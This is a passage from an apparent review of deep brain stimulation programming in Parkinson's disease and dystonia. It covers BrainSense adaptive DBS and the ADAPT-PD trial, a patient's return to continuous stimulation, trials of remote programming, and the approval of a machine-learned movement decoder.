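Souei and colleagues say that adverse events in dystonia fell from 12% to 5% in this study, "despite training solely on efficacy data". But the study had no patients with dystonia, used side effects as an input throughout, and reports no such fall. The figures may belong to another paper, but until someone identifies it, they are not evidence that constrained optimisation makes programming safer. The constraint is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests, since it covers only severe side effects that the patient notices and reports during the session.

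### What to do about a disagreement

No trial seems to have tested a full procedure for resolving these disagreements, but the studies suggest a sensible order of work.

1. Check that the proposed setting is safe to try. The clinician can compare it with the implant's limits and with any side effects the patient has had on nearby contacts, and should find out whether the program takes side effects into account at all. Cleartune does not. When Rajamani and colleagues tried its settings in five patients, symptoms improved by an average of 73%, compared with 65% on standard settings, but one patient developed dyskinesia and another became dizzy.

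2. Check what went into the proposal. For a program that uses images, this means the reconstructed position of the lead. For one that uses symptom scores, it means which symptoms counted, how much, and whether the scores changed clearly from one setting to the next. Wenzel and colleagues found that their algorithm worked better in patients whose sensor scores varied more during the search. The program may also have been unable to propose the expert's setting. Gülke and colleagues included three patients whose expert settings used 159 or 185 Hz, while CLOVER-DBS could only offer 130 Hz.

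3. If the patient can return quickly to the old setting, try both. Each needs the same waiting time and the same medication, and ideally neither the patient nor the examiner should know which is active. The examiner should note an overall impression and ask what matters most to the patient, as well as scoring the scale. If there is no clear difference, the patient's preference can decide.

4. Record the choice and the reason for it, whichever setting wins.

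The third step works only if the test lasts long enough to show the slowest effect that could change the decision. A thirty-second test can reveal a change in stiffness, but some effects take longer to appear. One of Wenzel and colleagues' patients developed dyskinesia only later, during the blinded comparison, and most of the reversals in the Illumina 3D study happened after patients had gone home.

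In dystonia, a short test can favour the wrong setting. Lange and colleagues note that the effects of stimulation largely disappear within 48 hours of stopping it, whereas the benefit of a new setting may take weeks or months to build up. A patient who switches could lose the old benefit within days and feel worse for some time, even if the new setting would eventually be better. If the patient alternated between programs every few days, the clinician would learn very little. A fairer test would keep each setting for several weeks, with a review date and prior agreement on which symptoms or side effects would justify switching back early.

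## BrainSense adaptive stimulation: limits set in advance

With StimFit or CLOVER-DBS, a clinician can reject a setting before the patient goes home with it. Medtronic's BrainSense adaptive DBS changes the amplitude far too often for a clinician to approve each change, so the clinician controls it mostly by choosing the signal, thresholds, limits and speeds beforehand.

The FDA approved BrainSense adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025, as an addition to a DBS system already on the market. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), Medtronic had built the adaptive function into its Percept implants but left it disabled. A software update can turn it on without another operation in people who already have the implant. Parkinson's disease is still the only condition for which the FDA has approved adaptive DBS, according to *Translational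 prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026).

### What the clinician chooses

The implant tracks power in a 5 Hz band around a peak that the clinician picks from the patient's recordings. The peak can lie anywhere from 8 to 30 Hz. Here, "beta power" means power in this band, even when the peak is just below the usual beta range.

The clinician also has to enter a lower and an upper limit for the amplitude. The software accepts any value from 0 to 25.5 mA for either limit, whereas upper limits in the main trial, ADAPT-PD, averaged about 3 mA. The safety of the range therefore depends almost entirely on the limits the clinician chooses.

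Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how clinicians in ADAPT-PD arrived at theirs. For control with two thresholds, the steps were:

1. With the patient off medication, find the highest safe amplitude that controls symptoms with minimal side effects. This is the upper limit.
2. With the patient on medication, find the lowest amplitude that still controls symptoms. This is the lower limit.
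3. Off medication, hold stimulation at the lower limit and average the beta power over 30 seconds. This is the upper threshold.
4. Still off medication, hold stimulation at the upper limit and average again. This is the lower threshold.
5. Test the speed of adjustment while the patient makes repeated wrist movements, then examine the patient again once the medication has taken effect.

The upper threshold is the patient's beta power when neither medication nor stimulation is helping much, so a higher reading later is a reasonable sign that the patient needs more current. In earlier studies, the amplitude could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back. The ADAPT-PD team chose a minimum amplitude that still treated the patient.

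Clinicians can also change how quickly stimulation adjusts, but they usually keep the preset speed. In a 2024 conference abstract on the trial, Herrington, Beudel and colleagues reported that ramp times stayed at the device's preset values in 65% of patients with one threshold and 72% of those with two.

### One threshold or two

In single-threshold mode, the implant compares beta power with one threshold. If the power stays above it for a fraction of a second, the implant raises the stimulation amplitude to the upper limit, by default within 250 milliseconds. When the power drops below the threshold, the implant returns the amplitude to the lower limit. This is meant to cut short the long bursts of beta activity that accompany symptoms. If both sides of the brain have a usable signal, a threshold crossing on one side changes the stimulation on both. Medtronic designed it this way because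 the implant briefly stops sensing after each change and could otherwise miss a burst on the other side.

Dual-threshold mode adjusts stimulation more slowly. The amplitude rises while beta power is above the upper threshold, falls while it is below the lower one, and holds steady between the two. The default ramps take 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down, which suits the gradual changes as medication takes effect and wears off. If only one side of the brain has a usable signal, that signal can control stimulation on both sides.

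Both modes follow fixed rules, and the thresholds stay the same until a clinician changes them.

### A dual-threshold example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The limits are 2.0 and 3.0 mA, and the beta power thresholds are 400 and 800 in arbitrary units. The amplitude starts at 2.4 mA. If the default ramp times apply to the whole range, it rises by 0.4 mA per minute and falls by 0.2 mA per minute. The example leaves out the short delay before each response and the drop in beta power that stronger stimulation normally causes.

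| Minutes | Beta power | What the implant does | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 950, above the upper threshold | Raises the amplitude | 2.4 to 2.8 mA |
| 1–6 | 600, between the thresholds | Holds it | 2.8 mA |
| 6–10 | 300, below the lower threshold | Lowers it to the limit | 2.8 to 2.0 mA |
| 10–12 | 300, still below | Stays at the limit | 2.0 mA |
| 12–15 | 600, between the thresholds | Holds it | 2.0 mA |

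Beta power is 600 in both holding periods, but the amplitude is 2.8 mA in the first and 2.0 mA in the second. The dose depends on past as well as current beta power. The implant could hold any amplitude from 2.0 to 3.0 mA for as long as the power stays between the thresholds.

### Inside the limits, but the wrong dose

Suppose the same patient's medication wears off in the afternoon. Controlling the stiffness would take 2.6 mA, but the amplitude is at 2.0 mA. If the recorded signal is weak, beta power might rise only from 300 to 700 and never reach the upper threshold. The amplitude then stays at 2.0 mA, 0.6 mA too low, although the implant is operating within all its limits. Under this rule, losing the signal altogether would have the same result, because a very low reading looks like good control. A peak that drifted out of the chosen band would too, and Medtronic's *Scientific compendium*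 acknowledges that the implant's home recordings can miss such shifts.

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) saw similar failures when they programmed eight patients in Berlin with dual-threshold control (*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*). At the first follow-up visit, stimulation had been stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 hemispheres. One patient's thresholds, set from a short recording in the clinic, were too high, so the amplitude stayed at its minimum while the patient still had symptoms of undertreatment.

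The lower limit can be set too low. Clinicians usually set it while the patient is on medication, which may hide how little the stimulation is helping. This happened in four of the eight patients, and Busch and colleagues recommend checking the lower limit off medication in such cases. That check seems wise for anyone starting adaptive stimulation, since patients will receive only the lower limit if the signal fades unnoticed.

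### Heartbeats, pulses and footsteps

According to Medtronic, placing the pulse generator on the right side of the chest reduces interference from the heartbeat, and so does using newer leads. During setup, software on the clinician's tablet also checks the recording for signs of heartbeat and movement.

To limit interference from its own pulses, the implant records from the contacts on either side of the one delivering current, so adaptive mode can stimulate only through the middle contacts of the lead. In two of the eight Berlin patients, the contacts that allowed sensing on one side of the brain were not the ones that worked best clinically. After each adjustment, the implant ignores the signal, by default for 0.55 seconds with one threshold and 2 seconds with two. The labelling tells clinicians not to use adaptive stimulation in patients with two pulse generators, because one could pick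 up the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity.

Movement may be harder to deal with. When one of the Berlin patients walked, the recorded power rose, mostly because of artifacts, and the stimulation amplitude rose with it. Dyskinesia can have the same effect, and the extra stimulation may then worsen the dyskinesia and produce more artifacts. The team switched to the signal from the less affected side, made the implant wait 3.6 seconds before responding, and reduced the upper limit on amplitude. Only the reduced limit guarantees that such a loop cannot push the amplitude beyond a level the patient tolerates.

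### Stopping the adaptation

Patients can pause adaptive stimulation with their handheld programmer. The implant then goes back to a fixed amplitude that the clinician chose earlier, so stimulation continues. Clinicians can reprogram the implant to narrow the limits, change the thresholds or return the patient to continuous stimulation.

During the setup phase of ADAPT-PD, the pause was part of the response to stimulation-related problems at 48 visits, involving 25 participants. In the next phase, the number fell to 10 visits.

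A person has to trigger this fallback mode. The FDA summary doesn't mention any automatic switch to continuous stimulation when the beta signal disappears. It reports that Medtronic assessed the risk of electromagnetic interference hiding the signal and that tests showed this risk was adequately controlled, but it gives no details of the safeguards.

The FDA gave weight to the pause when it approved the feature, noting that patients can always return to continuous stimulation if they feel worse. This safeguard protects patients who notice a problem, connect it with the stimulation and can use the programmer. ADAPT-PD excluded anyone who could not use the programmer or whose caregiver could not, so it provides little evidence of how well the safeguard works for them. The safeguard also depends on a suitable fixed amplitude. ADAPT-PD participants could return to settings that had worked well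 for them before the trial, but a newly implanted patient would have no earlier settings to return to.

Adaptation can stop by accident as well. One participant spent the whole evaluation phase on continuous stimulation because of a programming mistake.

### Who could use it in ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD enrolled 85 people at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All already had a Percept implant and were stable on continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on the main group of 68. The FDA summary covers both this group and the other 17, who received directional stimulation.

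Participants spent about a month on their usual continuous settings. Clinicians then had up to two months to adjust each adaptive mode, and participants spent 30 days on each mode that suited them. Those who could use both modes received them in random order. They knew the stimulation was adaptive but not which mode they were receiving.

In the main group, 15 of the 68 participants dropped out before completing the month of continuous stimulation. Eleven of the 15 had no usable brain signal: six had too much interference, four had a peak that was too weak or at the wrong frequency, and one left before anyone made a recording. A sixteenth participant left before the adaptive setup began. The table covers the remaining 52.

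| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Began the setup phase | 52 | 52 |
| Left for practical reasons | 3 | 3 |
| Clinicians could not set up the mode | 6 | 3 |
| Mode worked less well or had unacceptable side effects | 8 | 6 |
| Tried the mode for 30 days | 35 | 40 |
| Hours of good movement per day, continuous | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| Hours of good movement per day, adaptive | 12.9 | 13.6 |
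| Met the trial's criterion for success | 79% | 91% |

"Good movement" means time when the medication and stimulation were working and the patient had no troublesome dyskinesia. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour. With two thresholds, the average gain was 1.3 hours a day (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 2.3). The FDA considers a gain of one hour clinically significant. With one threshold, the average gain was 0.6 hours, which could easily be due to chance.

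Individual results varied a lot around the averages. In the dual-threshold mode, 22 patients had more good hours than on continuous stimulation and 13 had fewer, according to a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. In the single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had fewer.

The success rates are less impressive than they look. Patients still counted as successes if adaptive stimulation reduced their good movement by less than two hours a day. The rates also leave out people who had already found the mode unacceptable. When the FDA included them, the success rates fell to 64% with one threshold and 79% with two.

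### Side effects and staying on

Four participants had side effects related to stimulation before the adaptive setup began. During setup, 39 of 70 participants (56%) had them, as did 17 of 60 (28%) in the evaluation phase. The most common were worsening Parkinson's symptoms and dyskinesia, the expected effects of too little and too much stimulation, respectively. The count is broad because it includes complaints that led only to a routine change of settings. About 95% of the problems had resolved by the time of the FDA analysis.

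Bronte-Stewart and colleagues report no serious device-related events in the main group through the long-term follow-up. The FDA summary, which includes later data and covers all participants, lists two such events, a fall and a spinal fracture, in one participant.

After the evaluation phase, 44 of the 45 remaining participants in the main group chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, Medtronic's 2026 overview of the trial, describes this as 98% having "preferred" it to traditional DBS. But anyone who chose continuous stimulation had to leave the study, which may have swayed some people. When the researchers asked directly, 70% preferred the dual-threshold mode to their old stimulation, 10% preferred the old stimulation and 20% had no preference. The 44 who stayed were only 65% of the 68 who enrolled.

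Several participants left later because they preferred continuous stimulation after all. Physicians also withdrew two people from the long-term follow-up. Adaptive stimulation was not controlling one patient's symptoms. The other patient had fallen while receiving more stimulation than before, and the benefit was unclear.

### What the trial could not settle

ADAPT-PD can't show that adaptive stimulation is better than continuous stimulation. The trial randomized only the order of the two adaptive modes. Continuous stimulation always came first, and participants knew when they switched to the new treatment, so their hopes for it could have influenced their diaries. Medtronic acknowledges that it "cannot conclude superiority".

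The programming was also uneven, because clinicians had up to two months to improve the adaptive settings, while the continuous settings were the ones patients had arrived with. The extra attention may account for some of the 1.3 hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues, whose group includes a member of the ADAPT-PD team, note that reprogramming continuous stimulation typically brings gains of a similar size, though they say the data are limited. A fairer test would give both treatments the same number of programming visits.

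The trial's definition of success changed after the data were collected. The original rule allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, which was calculated from the trial's own results. The FDA found that this could make a false positive more likely, and the two-hour margin replaced it. The new margin was stricter, but because of the late change, the trial has no valid formal test of its main outcome. The FDA concluded that some carefully selected patients may benefit, but that it is unclear which ones.

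The side-effect figures have a similar weakness, because no group stayed on continuous stimulation for comparison. The trial also did not include people who had just had surgery. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least a month before starting adaptive stimulation in these patients, because the operation can temporarily suppress beta activity.

### Programming in an ordinary clinic

The eight Berlin patients needed between 4 and 13 programming visits, with an average of 7.8. One patient quit before programming was finished because the expected benefit did not justify the visits, and another went back to continuous stimulation because of persistent walking problems. The other six stayed on adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being improved on average, although the patients knew which treatment they were receiving.

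Busch and colleagues suggest setting up adaptive stimulation in three stages. First, the clinician selects the contacts and the beta peak, and the implant records beta power at home for several days during continuous stimulation. The clinician then sets the thresholds, initially at the 25th and 75th percentiles of daytime beta power, and chooses the amplitude limits. At further visits, the clinician corrects the thresholds and limits as needed.

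If the amplitude is stuck at its lower limit, the clinician should first lower the upper threshold so that beta power can cross it. If the amplitude is stuck at its upper limit, the clinician should first raise the lower threshold. The clinician should change the limits only if symptoms persist once the amplitude is moving properly. Raising the minimum amplitude without first adjusting the thresholds might relieve the symptoms, but the implant would still not be adapting.

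Thresholds can also go out of date. In 3 of the 16 hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days, requiring repeated corrections. The FDA advises regular follow-up, especially in the first two months, and prompt access to unscheduled visits when problems arise.

Medtronic has simplified the procedure since the trial. Clinicians can use home recordings from the start, and the company says patients need no visits off medication beyond the usual first programming session. That should spare patients some unpleasant mornings without medication. But in Berlin, the beta peak was sometimes hidden in readings taken on medication, and the lower limit often looked adequate when it was not.

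The problems described in 2026 mostly concern patient selection and workload. About a third of patients may be unable to use adaptive DBS, even after extensive optimisation by specialists, because their brain signal is not reliable enough, according to *Multitarget brain implants enable generalized decoding of Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2026). Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous stimulation as the default for anyone without a reliable signal. They also note that there is no agreed minimum level of beta activity and that the implant's built-in safeguards do not handle movement artifacts well enough.

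According to the review, it is unknown whether adaptive DBS saves clinicians time, because no large trial has compared the workload or the cost. *Authors' Comments on 'Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease'* (2026), a two-page letter by the same authors, followed the review in the same journal.

### The Electrode Identifier

The 2025 approval also included the BrainSense Electrode Identifier, which helps a clinician choose a contact when programming begins but has no part in adjusting the amplitude afterwards. It measures alpha and beta activity at individual contacts, using the top contact of the opposite lead as a reference, and guides the clinician towards what Medtronic calls the "sweet spot". The clinician then decides where to begin testing.

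Medtronic (2025) announced that the tool made initial programming 85% faster than traditional electrode selection. A later brochure, Medtronic's *Percept™ family with adaptive BrainSense™ technology*, advertises an initial contact in under two minutes, but a footnote says the results come from bench testing and "may not be indicative of clinical experience". Bench tests cannot show how long programming takes with a patient in the room, or whether the patient ends up with a better contact.

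The choice of contact also affects whether adaptive stimulation can be used later, because it needs a contact that allows sensing. Busch and colleagues look for one that has a clear beta peak, picks up little interference and relieves symptoms when tested. If the strongest signal and the best relief are at different contacts, the clinician may have to choose between the most effective stimulation and a usable signal on that side.

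## A patient who switched adaptive stimulation off

Benjamin Stecher, a writer and patient advocate, learned at 29 that he had Parkinson's disease. At one point he was taking about 20 pills a day. When a pill worked, he had an hour of writhing movements, then about 20 minutes of feeling fairly normal before the slowness and tremor returned. *Reprogramming the Brain* (Stecher and Fasano, 2024), which he wrote with his neurologist, Alfonso Fasano, describes this cycle. Surgeons implanted his electrodes in 2021, and he later said that adaptive DBS had almost "wiped away" many of his symptoms, according to a Being Patient article also titled *Reprogramming the Brain*.

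In September 2026 he announced that he had gone back to continuous stimulation. He gave his reasons in *The Problem with Adaptive DBS* (2026), a post on his blog, Tomorrow Edition.

Stecher does not name his device, but it is probably Medtronic's. The book says his doctors first turned on the adaptive settings in a North American clinical trial, and Fasano's hospital, Toronto Western, was one of the ten ADAPT-PD centres.

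### What he noticed and how he explained it

For several weeks, Stecher's stimulation kept dropping to the lowest amplitude allowed by the limits set at his last clinic visit. That amplitude was enough for sleep but not for an active day. He moved more slowly and less freely, slurred his speech, shuffled, froze more often and fell a few times.

He thinks the implant could not pick up a strong enough beta signal and so kept lowering the current, which he calls "railing low". This is plausible, because a dual-threshold controller lowers the current both when it loses the signal and when symptoms are well controlled. But the post includes no recordings, and thresholds set too high or a beta peak that had drifted out of the tracked band would look the same to a patient. His beta power may also really have been low, and his walking may have got worse for reasons that beta power does not reflect.

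The symptoms don't settle the matter either. Slower movement is consistent with too little stimulation, but slurred speech can also come from too much. Stecher does not report how he felt after returning to continuous stimulation, so even an informal before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

His remark about sleep may be the most useful clue. If his lower limit was only enough for sleep, either his clinicians had set it lower than the ADAPT-PD method would have, or his needs had increased since the visit. In both cases, raising the lower limit would probably have made the drops less harmful, even if nobody found the cause.

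One account shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Stecher had promoted adaptive DBS for years, so he is unlikely to have been looking for faults. He also knows far more about it than most patients, so someone else might have attributed the same symptoms to a few bad weeks.

ADAPT-PD gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. The FDA summary attributes 6 of the trial's 34 withdrawals to patients doing better on continuous stimulation. No patient withdrew because of a lost brain signal after the evaluation phase began. However, these figures would not include a patient who spent three weeks at the minimum amplitude and stayed in the trial after a clinician corrected the settings.

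### More than beta

Stecher also criticizes adaptive DBS more broadly for relying too heavily on beta activity. He points out that movement and medication can hide the signal, and that it can fade even as symptoms get worse. He would like controllers to also use data from wearable sensors. ADAPT-PD collected such data from a watch that measured tremor, slowness and dyskinesia, but used them only to assess the treatment, not to adjust stimulation.

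Fasano added a note to the post, saying that adaptive DBS "is able to do more than just detect Beta frequencies" and that doctors were learning new tricks daily now that it was on the market. This is a fair correction to the general claim, since Medtronic's controller, for example, can also follow a peak in the slower alpha range, though that peak could fade too. But Fasano does not identify the other signals or say whether any of them would have helped Stecher.

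### What a patient can change

Stecher complains that patients cannot make the small adjustments with adaptive DBS that they could make with continuous DBS, which "ties us to our clinics for every adjustment, no matter how minor". The table compares his account with the FDA summary and Medtronic's *Percept PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook*, a short US guide from January 2025. The comparison is based on the assumption that he has a Percept PC or a similar device.

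| Action | Can the patient do it? | Likely effect if the amplitude is stuck too low |
|---|---|---|
| Pause adaptive stimulation | Yes | Stimulation continues at a fixed amplitude chosen earlier by the clinician, which helps if that amplitude is high enough |
| Switch to another group of settings | Only if the clinician has set up more than one | Depends on what the clinician stored |
| Raise or lower stimulation with the arrows | Only if the clinician has enabled it; the handbook does not say whether this works during adaptive stimulation | A direct correction, if available |
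| Turn stimulation off | Yes, but Medtronic warns against doing so without first talking to the clinician | Symptoms would probably get worse |
| Change the thresholds or the adaptive limits | Neither document describes a way for patients to do this | Could correct the underlying problem |

The documents mostly support Stecher. A patient can stop the adaptation but apparently can't repair it. "Every adjustment" is a little too strong, because a clinician can store alternative groups of settings in advance, and a patient can pause the adaptation without an appointment. Stecher says that switching to continuous stimulation is easy, and he counts that option as an advantage of an adaptive device.

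He proposes that patients be able to adjust the adaptive range themselves to some extent. A cautious version would let them raise the lower limit slightly while the clinician kept control of the upper one. If the range were 2.0 to 3.0 mA, for instance, a patient might be able to raise the minimum to 2.4 mA. The implant would still deliver only amplitudes the clinician had already approved, but it would spend more time at the higher ones. This might leave a patient with dyskinesia worse off, so the option would not suit everyone.

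### Who could have acted sooner

Stecher could have paused the adaptation earlier, if his device worked this way. He does not explain why he put up with the symptoms for weeks, but he may have felt guilty about the hours his clinical team had spent adjusting the algorithm. Clinicians could make pausing easier by telling patients at the outset that it is a normal part of treatment and does not waste anyone's work.

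His clinicians could have corrected the settings once they knew about the problem, but the post does not say when he told them or whether they could see his data between visits. It mentions only that appointments for small changes are hard to arrange and are a burden on doctors.

The device could also have given a warning. The alerts in Medtronic's handbook cover the batteries and the connection between the programmer and the implant. None warns that the brain signal has faded or that stimulation has spent most of the day at its minimum. The handbook is only a summary, so the full manual may list other alerts. If the clinician has set this up, patients can record events such as taking a pill, and the app stores the current stimulation settings with each entry. With a "fall" button, a clinician could therefore see what the settings were when the patient pressed it, but only after checking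 the entries.

### What researchers thought about overrides

In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers who were developing adaptive DBS about these problems. The group included neurologists, surgeons, engineers and trial coordinators, and their work covered six movement and psychiatric disorders. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation, though this does not show how many favoured a particular solution.

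One researcher imagined a device that would warn patients before lowering stimulation so they could override the change. Stecher might have welcomed this, but an implant that adjusts itself throughout the day would produce too many warnings. A single alert after several hours at the lower limit seems more practical. Another researcher was less worried about control because trial participants could already switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time. Stecher did this, and his experience suggests that switching modes can be too drastic for everyday problems.

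Other researchers wanted to limit patients' control. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, the electrodes may stimulate part of the brain's reward system, and some feared that patients would overuse a device that made them feel good. They were more comfortable giving control to people with essential tremor. Parkinson's disease probably falls between the two. It is a movement disorder, but the FDA lists euphoria and disinhibition among the possible side effects of DBS, and a patient who feels euphoric may not want to turn the stimulation down.

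Not all patients want more control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most patients with conventional DBS preferred to leave the settings mainly to clinicians. Those patients had not lived with a controller that kept setting the amplitude too low, so their answers may not apply to Stecher's situation.

The researchers had no agreed rule for when a clinician should step in. One said this was hard to judge when the systems "are supposed to be autonomous". Nobody watches the devices constantly, and patients may not notice an inappropriate change. Another researcher suggested a button that would let a doctor turn stimulation down or off, but recognised that this would give the doctor control from a distance. The button would have been little use to Stecher, who needed more stimulation. A third researcher wanted clinicians to have access only if the patient gave permission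 each time.

Muñoz and colleagues recommend that patients and clinicians discuss during the consent process when each of them should intervene. Patients could also name a caregiver to help adjust the device or find medical care. A patient like Stecher might agree to pause the adaptation and phone the clinic after any unexplained fall or two days of unusually slow movement. The patient can follow such a rule without working out what has gone wrong with the signal.

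### Getting a correction without travelling

Remote programming could shorten the wait for a clinician's correction. The clinician examines the patient by video and changes the implant's settings over the internet. The FDA approved Abbott's system for this in 2020, according to *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, a review. Fasano's clinic has used it for a patient 1,500 km away, as Justich, Boogers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fixing a Shaky Video to Remotely Program Deep Brain Stimulation*. She had an Abbott implant, so her case does not show that Stecher's implant could be reprogrammed remotely.

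Two randomised trials reported in 2026 compared remote with in-person programming. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the first at a hospital in Shanghai (*Remote programming versus standard in-person programming following deep brain stimulation*). They assigned 25 patients to each method. The same physician programmed everyone, starting one month after surgery, with a second scheduled session at three months and extra sessions on request. After six months, raters who did not know which method each patient had received scored videos of the patients moving while off medication with stimulation on.

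Among the 41 patients who completed the trial, movement scores improved by 37.8% with remote programming and 35.9% with in-person programming. The researchers had decided in advance to call remote programming non-inferior if it was no more than 10 percentage points worse. At the lower confidence bound, it was 3.3 points worse, so it met that standard. It failed only under the harshest assumption about the nine missing patients, that those in the remote group did as badly as anyone observed and those in the in-person group did as well as anyone observed.

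The second trial took place at several German centres. Köglsperger, Shaik and colleagues (2026) summarised it in a conference abstract, *Remote deep brain stimulation programming for Parkinson's disease*, which lists Abbott under disclosures. They randomised 52 patients and analysed 48, this time assessing them on medication and after three months. The median MDS-UPDRS-III improvement was 23.0 points with in-person programming and 20.5 with remote programming.

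They concluded that remote programming was non-inferior, with a margin of 5 points, but the published numbers are ambiguous. They report a difference of −2.5 points (95% confidence interval −9.0 to 2.0) without saying which method a negative number favours. If they subtracted the in-person improvement from the remote one, in-person programming did better, and its advantage could be as large as 9 points, well beyond the margin. If they compared final scores instead, a negative number could favour remote programming, and the conclusion would hold. Until a full paper clarifies this, the Shanghai trial is the stronger evidence.

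Neither trial appears to have included adaptive stimulation. Wan and colleagues used fixed settings and mention closed-loop systems only as a future development, and the German abstract does not mention them. ADAPT-PD allowed remote visits while clinicians were adjusting the adaptive settings, but the FDA summary does not compare remote visits with clinic visits.

The Shanghai trial also could not show whether remote programming brings help sooner, because both groups had to wait a month for their first session. On that question, Wan and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre trial in which patients with access to remote programming noticed a benefit after an average of 15.1 days, versus 54.2 days for those programmed only in person. That result is encouraging, but it concerns the first weeks of treatment rather than a fault that appears years later.

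Evidence from long-term patients is more limited. *Influence of Online Sessions via a Deep Brain Stimulation Device* (2026) followed 16 people in Japan who had received their implants an average of 6.6 years earlier. Online sessions saved them 280 minutes per visit. Their movement did not get worse, but their sleep did, modestly. The study had no comparison group.

Remote programming saves patients the journey, but they still need an appointment. In Shanghai, follow-up sessions took an average of 22 minutes of a specialist's time, and remote patients had slightly more sessions than other patients (2.5 each, compared with 2.2). Some side effects in that trial went away after patients made the kind of small correction Stecher wanted to make, adjusting the stimulation intensity themselves without a session.

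How much a remote session could help a patient like him would depend on the fault. Raising the lower limit or choosing a better fixed amplitude might need only a video examination and some observation, though a clinician can't feel stiffness remotely. Setting new thresholds would also require recent recordings of the brain signal and perhaps a test without medication. For someone who has recently been falling, that test would be safer with another person in the room.

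## Controllers trained by machine learning, and who approves a new version

With BrainSense, a clinician picks the signal and sets the thresholds. In some research systems, a program uses the patient's recordings to choose both, and someone must then decide whether the implant should run the resulting controller. Each later change to the controller requires the same decision.

One such system, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), raises stimulation when the patient moves (Dixon, Strandquist and colleagues, 2024, *Movement-responsive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*). Beta power falls during movement, so a controller that follows it may reduce the current just when the patient needs help to move. To avoid this, the UCSF system uses a decoder, a formula that estimates from brain signals whether the patient's arm is moving.

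The 2026 review by Souei and colleagues reports faster typing and less dyskinesia with this system than with conventional DBS, and describes it as "maintaining efficacy over 14 months". The original paper reports more modest results, from a single patient.

### Training a decoder at home

The patient already had investigational Medtronic implants. They recorded from the subthalamic nucleus and from two areas on the surface of the brain, one that controls movement and one that processes touch. The training went as follows:

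1. The patient spent two hours at home doing ordinary things while the implants recorded. Software searched the recording for the frequency bands that accounted for most of the variation in the signal, and kept four from each recording site.
2. On six days, the patient spent about 25 minutes at home on set tasks such as finger tapping, wrist rotation and typing, without a researcher directly involved. A watch on each wrist measured acceleration, and readings above a threshold counted as movement.
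3. On an outside computer, software simulated the implant and tried 682 combinations of up to four bands for each side of the brain. It refined the best ones until their predictions matched the watch data as closely as possible.
4. The implant then ran the winning formula without the outside computer.

The core of the formula is a weighted sum:

s = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄

Each P is the power in one frequency band, and each w is a weight learned from the watch data. The implant raises the amplitude from 1.6 to 2.2 mA when s stays above a threshold for long enough, and lowers it again when s stays below the threshold for long enough.

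All the learning happens before the formula reaches the implant, which runs a fixed rule as BrainSense does. But here software fitted 36 numbers for the two sides of the brain, and they interact. A clinician can look at a single threshold and have some idea of what it will do, but few people could predict a decoder's behaviour by reading its weights, so anyone approving a decoder has to judge it by its results.

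### What the 14 months amounted to

The patient tested the system in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Each session compared three kinds of stimulation in random order, without the patient knowing which was running. One raised the current during movement, an "inverted" version lowered it, and the third kept it at 1.9 mA. The sessions covered 154 days, and the last took place 435 days after the training recordings, when the decoder was about 14 months old. If the three kinds of stimulation had equal time, the patient spent about 100 minutes on the kind that raised the current during movement.

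Compared with constant stimulation, the movement-responsive version shortened individual keypresses and reduced dyskinesia at rest, as measured by the watches. Overall typing speed was significantly higher only than with the inverted version. The patient's own ratings and arm movement speed were also not significantly better than with constant stimulation. The paper gives the same pair of p-values for the keypress and dyskinesia results, so one pair is probably a copying error.

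The summary of the published version, in the data release *Data from* (2025), does report faster typing than with conventional DBS. That may reflect a revised analysis or refer to the shorter keypresses. Either way, the constant stimulation was not the patient's usual treatment. It used a different electrode arrangement and an amplitude halfway between the two adaptive levels.

The decoder was about as accurate in live use as in testing. On a day of recordings kept back from training, its accuracy was 83% for the left side of the brain and 76% for the right, compared with 82% and 76% during the live sessions. But the kind of error on the right side changed. On the test day, that decoder detected movement too often, which would send extra current while the left hand was resting. In live use, it detected movement too rarely, so the current was often low while the left hand was moving. That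 may be why only the right hand's speed depended on the kind of stimulation. Someone who accepted the decoder because of its 76% accuracy would not have known that its errors could change in this way.

The researchers also had to adjust the decoder's thresholds by hand twice, because the strength of the brain signal had changed on one side by day 384 and on the other by day 429. Performance recovered, but the second adjustment came only six days before the final session.

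### Who decided what

| Decision | What Dixon and colleagues report | What they leave unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of signal | The researchers limited the search to 4–100 Hz, and software chose the bands | Whether anyone reviewed the choice and could reject it |
| Amplitude limits | 1.6 and 2.2 mA, set before the sessions at levels the patient could tolerate | Who approved them |
| Acceptance test | Predictions for a sixth day of recordings, kept back from training | A pass mark fixed in advance |
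| Installation | The decoder ran on the implant, and the patient started every change of stimulation | Who loaded the decoder and who authorised it |
| Repair | Manual threshold changes on two occasions | Who approved them, and whether a test came first |
| Reversal | The patient could return to the usual settings at any time with a handheld programmer | Whether the patient ever did, and when the researchers would have stepped in |

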